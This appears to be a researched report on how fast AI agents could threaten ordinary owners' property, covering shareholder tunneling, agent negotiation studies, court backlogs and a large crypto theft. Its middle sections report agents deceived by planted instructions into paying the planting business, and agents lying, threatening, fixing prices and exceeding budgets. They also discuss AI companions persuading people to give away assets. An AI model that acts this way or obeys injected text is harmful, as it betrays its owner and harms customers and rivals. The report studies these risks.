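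In one French case, a family that controlled the company Peronnet set up a second company that only family members owned. The second company built a warehouse, rented it to Peronnet and used the rent to repay the building loan. A minority shareholder sued, arguing that the family had taken an opportunity that belonged to all the owners. The court sided with the family, partly because Peronnet had a genuine use for the warehouse. Johnson and colleagues argue that courts in civil-law countries such as France often accept a plausible business purpose, while common-law judges look harder at whether a deal was fair.

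Dyck and Zingales (2004), in *Private Benefits of Control*, estimated what such opportunities are worth. For 393 sales of controlling stakes in 39 countries during the 1990s, they compared the price paid per share with the market price just after the announcement. If a company's shares are worth $100 million in total and someone pays $54 million for a 40% stake, the buyer has paid $14 million above the market price, presumably hoping to get something that other shareholders won't.

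That 14% was the average across countries, which ranged from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil, with the United States at about 1%. These figures are only a rough guide to what insiders take, because some buyers pay for prestige and others overpay.

Dyck and Zingales found that control was worth less in countries with better accounting standards, stronger rights for minority shareholders and better law enforcement. Tatiana Nenova's *The value of corporate voting rights and control* (2003) found something similar by comparing shares with different voting rights in 18 countries. Laws, enforcement, takeover rules and company charters together explained 68% of the differences between countries. But when Dyck and Zingales tested several explanations against one another, newspaper readership and tax compliance mattered most. Tax offices try to find out where a company's profits went, which also benefits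 small shareholders at no expense to them.

Investors who expect tunneling pay less for their shares, so they don't necessarily lose money from it. They do lose money if insiders later take more than the share price allowed for. AI agents could help insiders do this by splitting one large transfer into thousands of small contracts, each with a plausible purpose. If the amount taken from American companies rose from 1% of their value to 14%, the couple's $400,000 fund would lose about $52,000, even though it would still legally own all its shares.

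### Agents that take the first offer

The evidence on AI agents is newer and comes mostly from simulations. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, used an artificial market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI agents. A typical customer wanted a particular Mexican dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searched for restaurants, questioned their agents, received offers and paid. The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer minus the price, counting the value as zero if the purchase missed any requirement.

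When the customers' agents started with the three businesses that matched best, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Showing agents 100 search results instead of three reduced customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

All the models strongly favoured the first business to make an offer, accepting the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, where it accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

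An agent that always takes the first offer can't find out whether a later one is better, though this does no harm when the offers are equally good. If offers are spread evenly between $90 and $110, the first will cost $100 on average, while the cheapest of three will average $95. Sellers of ordinary goods would also start competing on speed, as some stock traders do, and would have little reason to cut prices if they could win customers by answering a fraction of a second sooner.

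The researchers also let businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents with fake awards, invented reviews and text disguised as instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and the false instructions often led them to send all their payments to the business that planted the text. None of these agents had any reason to betray its customer, so even an agent designed to be loyal can end up serving someone else.

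These models are at least a year old, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. But sellers' agents have improved too. The customers were simulated, so the study can't show whether people would notice a poor deal.

### The price of a weaker agent

An owner with a loyal agent can still lose to someone with a better one. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over cars, electronics and property at real list prices. Only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers had estimated, and only the buyer's agent knew the buyer's budget. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong model, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models were the weak ones. The comparison uses 39 negotiations that ended in a deal with every pairing of models.

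A weak buyer's agent paid 1% to 2% more than a strong one when negotiating with a strong seller's agent. A weak seller's agent got 7% to 14% less than a strong one when negotiating with a strong buyer's agent. If the couple sold their $350,000 house through a weak agent against a strong buyer's agent, they would lose between $24,000 and $49,000.

A more capable agent does not always get a larger share of the gains from a deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers bargaining between buyers and suppliers in a supply chain. The most capable class of models missed only about 1% of the gains available to the two sides together, compared with an average of nearly 5% for all models. But in several of the settings, capability had little or no effect on how the two sides divided those gains.

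Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides the best evidence on whether people notice. In December 2025 the company gave 69 employees $100 each, and its model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and which of their belongings they wanted to sell. Claude agents then did all the bargaining without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one that bought a man a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and the employees exchanged the goods.

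The company also ran three other versions of the market without exchanging any goods. In two of them, each person was equally likely to get the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 or the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent. For the same item, Opus on average got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so the weaker agent cost its owner roughly 12% or 13% of the average price per trade. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

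Participants then reviewed the results of all four versions, without knowing which model had acted for them, and rated each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people represented by Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

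These volunteers at an AI company were trading ping-pong balls and old bicycles. People selling a house would check the price more carefully, but they would have less information, because an owner usually sees only one outcome and the volunteers could compare four.

An owner who makes few deals would struggle to detect bad service, even with careful records. Suppose her agent gets prices that are 2% worse than they should be, and prices vary by about 20% from one deal to the next for innocent reasons. She would need records of about 400 deals to be reasonably sure that the agent was getting worse prices than it should. At one large purchase a month, that would take about 33 years. An agent that made 400 deals a day would produce the same amount of evidence in a day, so speed can make bad service easier to detect, although someone would still have to collect the records and know what a good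 price would have been.

Owners can avoid some of this disadvantage by pooling their money. An index fund with $1 trillion could spend $100 million a year, or one basis point of its assets, on the best agents available. This works only if the best agents are for sale, and it doesn't help the couple when they sell their house.

### Agents that cheat for their owners

Some agents may serve their owners too eagerly. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, several AI agents run rival vending-machine businesses at one location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, tries to make a profit and can email the others.

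Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 2,583 of these emails from 20 simulated years and 13 models. They classed 12.6% as misaligned, meaning that the email contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to fix prices. False claims were the most common. About three quarters of the agents sent at least one misaligned email, although their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade it.

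An agent's odds of writing a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high when it was replying to a misaligned email, and 1.58 times as high when its stock was running low. Li and colleagues found no evidence that more capable models targeted weaker ones. This is mildly reassuring for owners with weaker agents, but the finding is about what the agents wrote, not the prices they got.

More recent models have behaved similarly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 made up a competing quote to get a better price from a supplier, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a later contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its two rivals and soon sold below it. TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished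 first, with about $7,400.

An owner who looked only at the bank balance would have been pleased with that agent, but a real business could have been prosecuted for what its agent did, because price-fixing is a crime in the United States. The couple would more often be harmed by such agents, either as customers paying the fixed price or because their own agent had believed a lie. Their agent would have to check what other agents told it, and the couple would have to forbid it to make money in certain ways.

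### When the owner says yes

The losses described so far happen without the owner's knowledge, but a far more capable system could also persuade her to hand over property willingly.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit compares people in this position with five-year-olds. A child has preferences, but parents can usually change them, sometimes with threats or tricks but often just by explaining the consequences or showing the child something new. Children also know much less than adults, who could easily exploit them, so the law protects children with a patchwork of rules. For example, anyone may try to teach a child to like spinach, but under American law a child can usually cancel a contract with an adult. Kulveit suggests that adults may come to need similar protection from AI. If they do, he argues, economists could no longer start from the usual liberal assumptions, which treat people's preferences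 as their own.

AI systems can already persuade people to some extent. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated policy questions with either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the debates in which one side did better. Changing someone's view on a policy is much easier than persuading them to give up their house, but GPT-4 is several generations old.

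People lose a lot of money through transfers they make themselves. The FBI reported that Americans aged 60 and over lost nearly $5 billion to internet crime in 2024, and fraudsters often get their victims to send the money. Banks record these payments as valid. Since October 2024, banks in Britain have had to repay up to £85,000 each to most victims of this kind of fraud.

Property rights include the freedom to sell cheaply or give things away, so a bad bargain alone doesn't violate them. A widow who gives $50,000 to her church after a moving sermon has used her property, even if her children think she was foolish. Courts therefore look at how the owner came to agree, and can undo a transfer that resulted from fraud, threats or undue influence, which means improper pressure from someone the owner trusts or depends on. In English law, if the owner trusted the recipient with her affairs and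 ordinary motives don't explain the gift, the recipient has to show that the owner decided freely. Proof that she had independent advice usually helps.

This rule would suit some cases involving AI. Suppose an AI companion talks to the widow every day for two years, then suggests that she leave her house to a foundation run by the companion's maker. It has told no lies and made no threats. If courts treated the companion as they treat a trusted adviser, the company would have to prove that she had decided freely.

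A transfer can reasonably be counted as an exercise of the owner's property rights if she would make the same choice after some time away from the persuader, with advice from someone who gains nothing from the transfer. If she wouldn't, the law protected her title only until someone persuaded her to give it up.

The test fails if the persuasion has permanently changed what she wants. As Kulveit notes, a child of religious parents will probably come to believe in God, and few such believers want anyone to remove the belief. The widow might likewise sincerely confirm her gift a year later. Her testimony would then be useless as evidence, and a court would have to examine the company's records to see whether it had trained or instructed the companion to get her to make the gift.

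Too much protection would also harm owners. If courts undid every sale to a cleverer buyer, buyers would avoid human sellers or offer them less. Protectors can abuse their position, as court-appointed guardians of the Osage did. Liberal societies already restrict persuasion in a few areas, such as tobacco advertising, without treating adults as children. Rules about transferring a home or most of someone's savings could be similarly narrow.

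### Duties, auditors and limits

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put a client's interests first. Trustees and American investment advisers owe it. Legislators could extend it to AI agents, but an agent that isn't a legal person and owns nothing can't pay damages, so the duty would have to fall on the firm that supplies it. The law could forbid that firm from taking undisclosed payments from sellers or trading for itself on what it learns from clients.

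Such a duty would give owners the claim in court that they need, but they would still need another way to know when to bring it. Osage guardians also had a legal duty to their wards. Even with detailed records of every order, Sagade and colleagues could not tell whether any broker had broken its duty to get customers a good price.

One suggested check is to compare the results a firm gets for its customers with those it gets for itself. Regulators could require suppliers of AI agents to publish this comparison. A widening gap would be an early sign that owners were getting second-rate service.

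Independent auditing agents could check individual deals, possibly with the method Li and colleagues used to study emails. One AI system picked out each factual claim, such as a price or a stock level, and ordinary code compared it with the simulation's records. An auditor could do the same for the couple's agent wherever reliable records exist. It would not need to be as capable as the agent, because checking a price is usually easier than negotiating one.

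A second auditor helps less if it tends to miss the same bad deals as the first. Suppose each misses 10% of bad deals. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. If the second misses half of the deals the first misses, both will miss 5%. Owners should therefore prefer auditors from different developers. They could also pay an auditor a share of any money it recovers, giving it the same kind of incentive that makes tax offices useful to shareholders.

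Spending limits don't require anyone to detect a bad deal, but the agent shouldn't be what enforces them. Zhu and colleagues told each buyer's agent to reject any price above its budget. The smallest Qwen model broke this rule in about 12% of cases, and the reasoning model o3 in about 3%. A bank or payment network can refuse a payment over the limit even if the agent has agreed to it. Bansal and colleagues describe Google's protocol for payments by agents, which moves toward such outside enforcement by using cryptographically signed "mandates".

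Owners should set limits per month and not only per payment, since an agent with a limit of $100 per payment could spend $100,000 in a day by making 1,000 payments. If an agent can transfer at most 1% of an owner's remaining wealth each month, she can lose no more than about 11% to transfers in a year. But a cap on payments doesn't stop an agent from investing badly.

Owners may also do better if they don't tell their agents their true spending limit. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, agents with large budgets bargained less, and average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the highest and lowest budgets. Some agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price. An owner could set her true limit at her bank and give her agent a lower one.

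Cooling-off periods help when the owner herself has made the mistake. American homeowners can cancel many loans secured on their homes within three business days. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for an extra 72 hours if they suspect fraud. But an AI persuader that works 100 times as fast as a human could do 300 days of human work in three days, so the rules would also have to keep it from contacting the owner during the cooling-off period.

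The right to cancel has a price, because the buyer bears the risk that the owner will back out if the asset rises in value. For shares whose price typically varies by 20% a year, standard option-pricing formulas put the value of a three-day right to cancel at about 0.9% of the price. On a sale of the couple's whole fund, that is about $3,500, far more than faster traders would cost them. A waiting period therefore suits houses, large gifts and changes in who manages an owner's money better than everyday trading. It also works best if the asset does not change hands until the period ends. If a buyer's agent could resell the house a hundred times in those three days, the couple would need a court to work out who owned it.

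## Whether courts, registers and custodians would keep up

That court would need months to decide, and other cases would be waiting. Courts, land registries and custodians can check who owns what only as fast as their staff can work. They could fail the couple if claims arrived faster than staff could examine them, or if a thief could move assets out of reach before anyone noticed. But long before AI, owners were already losing property just because they responded late.

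### Deadlines that slow owners already miss

Legal deadlines protect people from claims that are too old to check because witnesses have died or papers have gone missing. But an owner who misses a deadline can lose her property. The examples in the table all apply in Ohio except the tax deadline, which comes from Minnesota.

| What the owner must do | Time allowed | What she loses if she is late |
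|---|---|---|
| Answer a lawsuit | 28 days after receiving it | The case |
| Tell her bank about a thief's electronic transfers | 60 days after the statement that shows them | Her right to a refund of later thefts |
| Pay overdue property tax | 3 years | The home |
| Contact her bank about a dormant account | Usually 3 to 5 years | The account, which the state holds until she claims it |
| Sue over a broken written contract | 6 years | The claim |
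| Evict someone who openly occupies her land | 21 years | The land, through a rule called adverse possession |

Most people who miss the first deadline in a lawsuit are in debt. If a defendant doesn't reply, the court can enter a default judgment, an automatic win for whoever sued. Up to 82% of American debt suits end this way, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *To Reform Debt Collection Litigation, Courts Need Better Data* (2022). The winner can then have the court seize wages, belongings or everything in a bank account. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) reports that there were up to 4.7 million of these suits in 2022 and that the number rose sharply over the next two years.

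A single company can file a large share of debt collection lawsuits. In four states with data, LVNV Funding filed nearly five times as many suits in 2025 as in 2019, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026). Many of the debts may be genuine, but a judge who hears from only one side is unlikely to spot those that aren't.

States usually sell unclaimed shares and owe the owner only the proceeds. If the shares then rose in value by 30% a year, an owner who came forward ten years later would get about a fourteenth of what the shares were worth by then. In 2025 Ohio's legislature voted to keep money that had gone unclaimed for ten years and to put $600 million of it towards a football stadium. The legislature gave the owners another ten years to claim their money.

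Geraldine Tyler, a Minneapolis woman who was in her nineties when the Supreme Court ruled on her case, lost her flat after she moved into assisted living and nobody paid the property tax. She owed $2,300 in tax and $13,000 in interest and penalties, according to National Taxpayers Union's *Minnesota tax officials lose 9-0 in Supreme Court in property tax case*. Minnesota gave late owners three years to pay before it took title, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Surplus from home's tax forfeiture sale must be returned to owner*. Hennepin County sold the flat for $40,000 and kept all the money.

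In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let Geraldine Tyler sue for the $25,000 that the county kept beyond her tax debt when it sold her home, because a government that keeps more than it is owed is taking private property without compensation. The county could still sell the home, so the ruling doesn't protect the title of an owner who pays late, but it does protect most of her purchasing power if the sale fetches a fair price.

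All these deadlines run in calendar time, so faster agents would not shorten them, but owners might face many more. Suppose the couple overlook one notice in every hundred. If they receive one a year, they have a 26% chance of missing at least one in 30 years. If claimants' agents send them one a week, they have a 41% chance of missing at least one in the first year. An agent of their own could fix this, since at a speed ratio of 100 it could do nearly eight years of human-pace work in 28 days.

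Lawmakers can also require a warning before an owner loses anything. In England, someone who has occupied registered land for ten years can apply to become its owner. The Land Registry then writes to the existing owner, who has 65 working days to respond and can usually defeat the claim by objecting.

### When claims arrive faster than judgments

Suppose a court decides 1,000 cases a month, starts with no backlog and takes cases in the order they arrive.

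| New cases a month | Cases waiting after a year | Wait for a case filed then |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | None |
| 1,500 | 6,000 | 6 months |
| 10,000 | 108,000 | 9 years |

With twice as many judges, courts could easily handle 1,500 cases a month, but at 10,000 a month the wait would still grow to four years after one year. Screening cases quickly would help more than doubling the number of judges. If the 9,000 extra cases were hopeless and each took a tenth of the usual time to dismiss, the wait after a year would be about 11 months. If each took a hundredth of the usual time, it would be about one month.

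Delay helps whoever holds the disputed asset. Suppose someone wrongly keeps $100,000 of the couple's money for nine years and doubles it by investing at 8% a year. If the court then orders repayment with 5% interest, the couple get $155,000 and the wrongdoer keeps $45,000. If investments grew by 30% a year instead, the wrongdoer would keep about $900,000. Even at 8%, accepting $78,000 at the start and investing it would leave the couple as well off as waiting nine years for a case they were certain to win.

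Delay can also help someone who has no case. The couple could keep living in their house while a claim against it was pending, but few people would buy it. An agent could file a weak claim and offer to drop it for $5,000. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) puts the filing fee in federal courts at $405, about twice the median in state courts. At about $200 a claim in state court, the scheme would break even if one owner in 25 paid.

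### What AI has done to filings so far

For about two decades, people without lawyers accounted for around 11% of American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. Shah and Levy found that the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, with 41,490 such cases compared with an average of 23,210 before AI tools spread. By the second quarter of 2025, these cases were also generating 158% more docket entries (such as motions and orders) per court in their first six months. A detector flagged AI-written text in 18% of a sample of complaints from early 2026 and in almost none from before ChatGPT.

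Courts closed these cases about as quickly as before, so the federal system has not yet fallen behind on that measure, but some judges expect it to. Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal district judge in Minnesota, has called the surge "an existential threat to the federal courts", according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*.

The new complaints tend to look stronger than they are. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) used features of the writing to identify complaints that AI had probably helped to draft. These had 37% more legal citations per thousand words than other recent complaints by people without lawyers, but courts dismissed 61% of them, compared with 54% of the others. Most came from people who had not appeared in the data before, so the filers seem to be many ordinary people using chatbots rather than a few agents each filing thousands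 of complaints.

Some of the growth is in cases about homes. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of real-property cases brought by people without lawyers rose by 7 percentage points. Lawyers told Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, that suits against the companies that collect mortgage payments now contain invented citations and long-debunked arguments.

State courts handle far more cases, but researchers know less about them. In November 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reported signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California. It also showed that uncalibrated detectors are unreliable, as one flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

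Employment tribunals come closest to the overloaded court in the example. Australia's Fair Work Commission received 44,039 claims in ten months, almost as many as in the whole of the previous year, which had been a record. Its *General Manager statement* (2026) calls the workload "unsustainable". In *President's statement* (2026), the commission's president, Hatcher, blamed AI for most of the increase in workload, which was over 70% in three years. He reasoned that dismissal claims used to follow the state of the job market and stopped doing so at about the time AI tools became popular.

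In Britain, claims against employers rose by 39% in a year and the backlog grew by 55% to 64,000, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. The evidence that AI is responsible is weaker there, as judges describe the evidence of its effect on the complexity of claims as anecdotal, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026).

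Agencies that invite public comments have had much larger floods, the largest of them produced without modern AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a federal internet rule in 2017 were fake. One college student submitted 7.7 million of them with simple software. In 2025 an AI-powered platform sent Southern California's air quality regulator more than 20,000 comments opposing limits on gas heaters, and the regulator's board rejected the limits. A British service called Objector sells AI-written objections to neighbours' building plans for £45, so an owner who wants to extend her house may face more objections.

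Most courts and tribunals have responded with rules about disclosure. Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses AI to prepare a document for Australia's Fair Work Commission has had to say so and check that the document is accurate, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026). The commission is also trying to settle disputes informally within weeks. Other courts are considering how much they must hear from each litigant. Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's appeal court has warned litigants that there is a limit to this, as Mach (2026) reported in *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*.

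Disclosure rules discourage careless people, but they wouldn't stop an agent that files weak claims for profit. Higher fees might, although they would also deter poor people with good cases. If courts instead took a deposit and returned it when a claim survived a first check, mainly those who filed hopeless claims would lose money.

### Faster judges and busier defendants

AI can also speed up courts. Los Angeles Superior Court is testing it to check documents in debt suits. Preliminary results in Pew Charitable Trusts' 2026 article suggest that reviewers with AI support make 53% fewer errors and take 33% less time, which would let them handle about 50% more files. If the same held for everything a court does, the court in the example could handle 1,500 cases a month, but not 10,000.

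To handle 10,000 cases a month, a court would probably have to let AI decide most of them and keep human judges for appeals. If 5% of the losers appealed, the judges would have 500 cases a month, well within their capacity. But if appeals were cheap to file and every losing agent filed one, the judges would have 10,000 again. Owners would also need a way to tell whether the system was treating them fairly, which is hard to judge from a single case.

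So far, people have used AI more to start lawsuits than to defend themselves. In the federal data, cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer roughly doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while those in which only the defendant lacked one fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Most debt suits are in state courts, though, so the federal data are a poor measure of change among defendants. In Oregon, fewer than 4% of people sued for debt file an answer, according to the Debt Collection Lab. A cheap agent that only filed answers on time could therefore save many people from losing automatically.

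Courts can handle millions of debt suits partly because so few defendants respond. Suppose 82% of a court's cases end by default, and each of those takes a tenth as long as a contested case. If every defendant's AI agent filed an answer and every case was then contested, the court would have nearly four times as much work from the same number of lawsuits. Better protection for poor defendants could therefore mean longer waits for everyone, unless creditors responded by suing less often.

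### Which transfers someone can undo

A slow court is less dangerous if it can put things right in the end. Whether it can do so depends on the asset.

| Asset | Who can undo a theft | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bank deposits | The bank, which normally has to refund electronic transfers the customer did not authorise | Money she sent herself is harder to recover |
| Registered shares | The broker or custodian, or a court | An innocent buyer can usually keep the shares, so the victim gets replacements or money |
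| Land | A court, which can cancel a forged deed | The case may take months or years |
| Crypto tokens | Usually nobody, although some issuers can freeze their own tokens | The thief may exchange them for tokens that nobody can freeze |

Even with bank money, victims depend on someone acting quickly. In 2024 the FBI tried to stop $848 million of fraudulent payments and froze about two thirds of it. Exchange officials had a much easier task after the Flash Crash because they could cancel trades before settlement.

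### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, which held the tokens as a custodian for its customers. Scripps News' *North Korean hackers suspected in record $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* (2026) described the theft as a record.

According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the thieves spent five months getting into employees' computers, partly by staging job interviews for a company that did not exist. They reached the systems of two wallet developers on 20 October. Nine days later, they emptied five online wallets of 233 million units of one token within four minutes, then moved on to others.

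The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied it. The FBI also asked exchanges and other crypto companies to block transactions with the thieves' addresses, as Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. By 3 November, Binance counted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, as frozen or intercepted. That share was unusually high. Two months after thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit in 2025, the exchange reported that only about 4% was frozen.

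How much AI mattered is in dispute. Some security experts have warned that North Korean groups may be using AI to carry out such thefts. Ori Segal, a security executive, told *The Jerusalem Post* in November 2026 that the only new element was Binance's own AI tool, which the thieves had turned against it. Binance's account fits Segal's view better. The tool helped the thieves at one important step, but swindlers staged fake interviews long before AI, and emptying the wallets took only an ordinary program. Giving AI tools wide access to their systems may therefore put custodians at risk even if no attacker has better AI than they do.

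AI could play a larger part in the next theft by shortening the preparation. At ten times the speed, five months of work would take about two weeks. Binance had already found and replaced one infected computer in June. With less time between the first break-in and the theft, a custodian would have fewer chances to find any others.

Ten years earlier, in 2016, thieves whom American prosecutors later linked to North Korea sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York orders to pay out $951 million belonging to Bangladesh's central bank. The New York Fed held back about $850 million, and another bank questioned a misspelt name, which saved $20 million more. The other $81 million reached the Philippines, and Bangladesh recovered only about $15 million of it within a year. Once the money was gone, a conventional bank was hardly better at getting it back than a crypto exchange. The difference was that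 several people had to handle the orders before the money moved.

Conventional custodians can also fail for years before anyone notices. Bernard Madoff's investment firm sent customers statements listing shares it had never bought. When the firm collapsed in 2008, customers had lost nearly $20 billion of the money they had put in. A court-appointed trustee has recovered more than $14 billion, largely from investors who had withdrawn more than they paid in, but the recovery took more than 15 years.

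Binance promised to cover its customers' losses and said it had replaced 98% of the affected tokens by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Its customers depended on the company being able and willing to pay. If the Columbus couple's broker failed and their fund shares were missing, a protection fund that Congress created in 1970 would cover up to $500,000. That is more than their shares are worth, but the protection fund could not cover every investor in the country at once.

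### What safeguards would cost in speed

Delayed settlement gives people time to find a mistake before an asset changes hands. American share trades settle one business day after the deal. On the couple's whole fund, a day's delay costs about $88 in lost return at 8% a year. For an agent whose capital doubles every year, the same delay on the same sum would cost about $760.

Fast traders have tolerated settlement delays for years, because a clearing house adds up each firm's purchases and sales and settles only the difference. A firm can trade thousands of times in a day and owe almost nothing at the end. Agents probably wouldn't abandon markets over a one-day delay of this kind, though they might press to shorten it, as people have. When American markets cut settlement from two days to one in May 2024, the collateral that brokers had to post fell by about $3 billion, or 23%.

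It takes a person minutes or hours to confirm each large transfer, so human confirmation is practical only for a small number of them. If a custodian had 200 very large transfers a day and a person spent 15 minutes on each, seven employees could do the work. If Binance's systems had stopped all withdrawals above $100 million an hour until someone approved them, the thieves might have got away with less than 2% of what they took, provided the limit ran on a system the thieves did not control.

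People can also approve the wrong transfer. In the Bybit theft, staff signed off because their screens showed a harmless one. Agents that profit from moving large sums within seconds would probably avoid custodians that require human confirmation, but agents with savings to protect might choose them.

Title insurance causes little delay, but it pays owners money instead of returning their house. An American buyer typically pays a one-off premium of about 0.5% of the price, or $1,750 for the couple's house. Most of that pays for searching the records and running the business, and only about 5% goes on claims. An ordinary policy covers flaws that existed when the owner bought, so the couple would need a broader one to cover a deed forged later. Policies also cap the payout, and after a boom that amount might buy much less house. Agents would have little reason to avoid insurance that software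 could price in seconds. But insurers rely on claims being rare, and they could not pay if someone corrupted thousands of land records at once.

A reversible register lets an authorised official correct an entry after a theft. Buyers would pay less for assets on such a register because they might have to give them back. Registers can reduce that risk by letting innocent buyers keep the asset and compensating the victim. Nobody would then have to unwind every sale of a house that had changed hands a hundred times. Fast traders seem willing to accept some reversibility, since traders hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of the largest dollar-backed crypto tokens, which their issuers can freeze.

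Frequent traders have bypassed a slow property register before. In the 1990s, American lenders were selling mortgages to one another so often that they resented the time and fees of recording each sale with a county. They set up a private database called MERS and entered its name in county records as a stand-in for whoever owned the loan. By about 2011 it covered some 60 million loans, roughly half of American mortgages. When house prices collapsed, homeowners and judges often struggled to find out who owned a loan and had the right to foreclose. Some bank employees had signed thousands of sworn statements for the courts without reading them.

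Agents could do something similar with land itself. They could put each house in its own company and trade the company's shares on a faster ledger. The county's records would still name the right owner, the company, but would no longer show who controlled the house. A sharp rise in the number of homes owned by such companies would be a warning that the public register was losing its importance. A state could refuse to enforce any sale that bypassed its register if its lawmakers wanted to.

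## Whether lobbying and elections would change the rules

Owners can lose property without any theft or forgery if legislators change the rules of ownership, because even a court that works perfectly will enforce the new rules. Jan Kulveit objects that most economic models assume that property is secure, although its security depends on who governs. A property right is often just a row in a database, and it protects nobody unless the state is willing and able to enforce it.

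Kulveit cites Trammell and Patel's forecast that patient investors would end up owning nearly everything as one example of reasoning that assumes too much. He illustrates the danger with an argument that relies on ten assumptions, each 60% likely to be right. If they are independent, the chance that all ten hold is about 0.6%.

### Lawful ways to lose property

Suppose the land under the Columbus couple's house accounts for $70,000 of the property's $350,000 value and would rent for $3,500 a year. Companies looking for server sites then push the rent up tenfold, to $35,000, and Ohio introduces a tax of 80% of land rent. The couple would owe $28,000 a year out of an income of about $36,000 (their pension plus 4% of the fund), so they would have to sell.

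The owners would still get about $140,000 for the land, because a buyer who wanted a 5% return could keep $7,000 of the rent each year after tax. They would lose title and control but end up richer than before the boom. If the tax took all the rent, they would get nothing for the land. Many economists like land taxes because they don't reduce the supply of land, so some might defend such a tax even if it moved people out of their homes.

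Other changes to the law would affect the couple differently.

| Change in the law | Effect on the couple |
|---|---|
| A yearly tax of 2% on all wealth | After 30 years they have 45% less than they would have had |
| Companies that make up a tenth of their fund must give half of their shares to someone else | The fund loses $20,000 |
| Shareholders must answer company notices within an hour or lose their votes | They lose nothing at first, but insiders find it easier to issue themselves cheap shares |

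Whether a change like this amounts to expropriation depends on what owners get in return. A tax might leave the couple better off if it pays for courts or comes back to them as a dividend.

### How an industry captures its regulators

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve a regulated group's interests over the public's. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). The gains from a favourable rule go to a few companies, while the costs fall on millions of people who each lose little.

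Suppose a rule costs each of 130 million American households $10 a year and brings ten companies $130 million each. If a household spent an hour reading about the rule, that hour would be worth more than the money it could save. Each company could spend $50 million on lobbying and still profit in the first year. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new long-distance airline start since its creation in 1938. But Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and later closed the board, although most of the big airlines had opposed deregulation.

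Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought scholars were too quick to infer regulatory capture whenever an industry gained. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they argued that anyone alleging capture should show what the public interest is, that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.

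If a land registry cut the time owners have to answer a claim from 65 working days to one hour, after lobbying by companies whose AI agents trade houses, a critic could easily find evidence of the lobbying. It would be harder to prove that the longer deadline was better for the public, because quicker sales help buyers and sellers too.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would do better with no regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation is worse than it should be but still useful. Even a registry that favoured fast traders would probably be worth repairing, since owners would be worse off without one.

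### What political money buys

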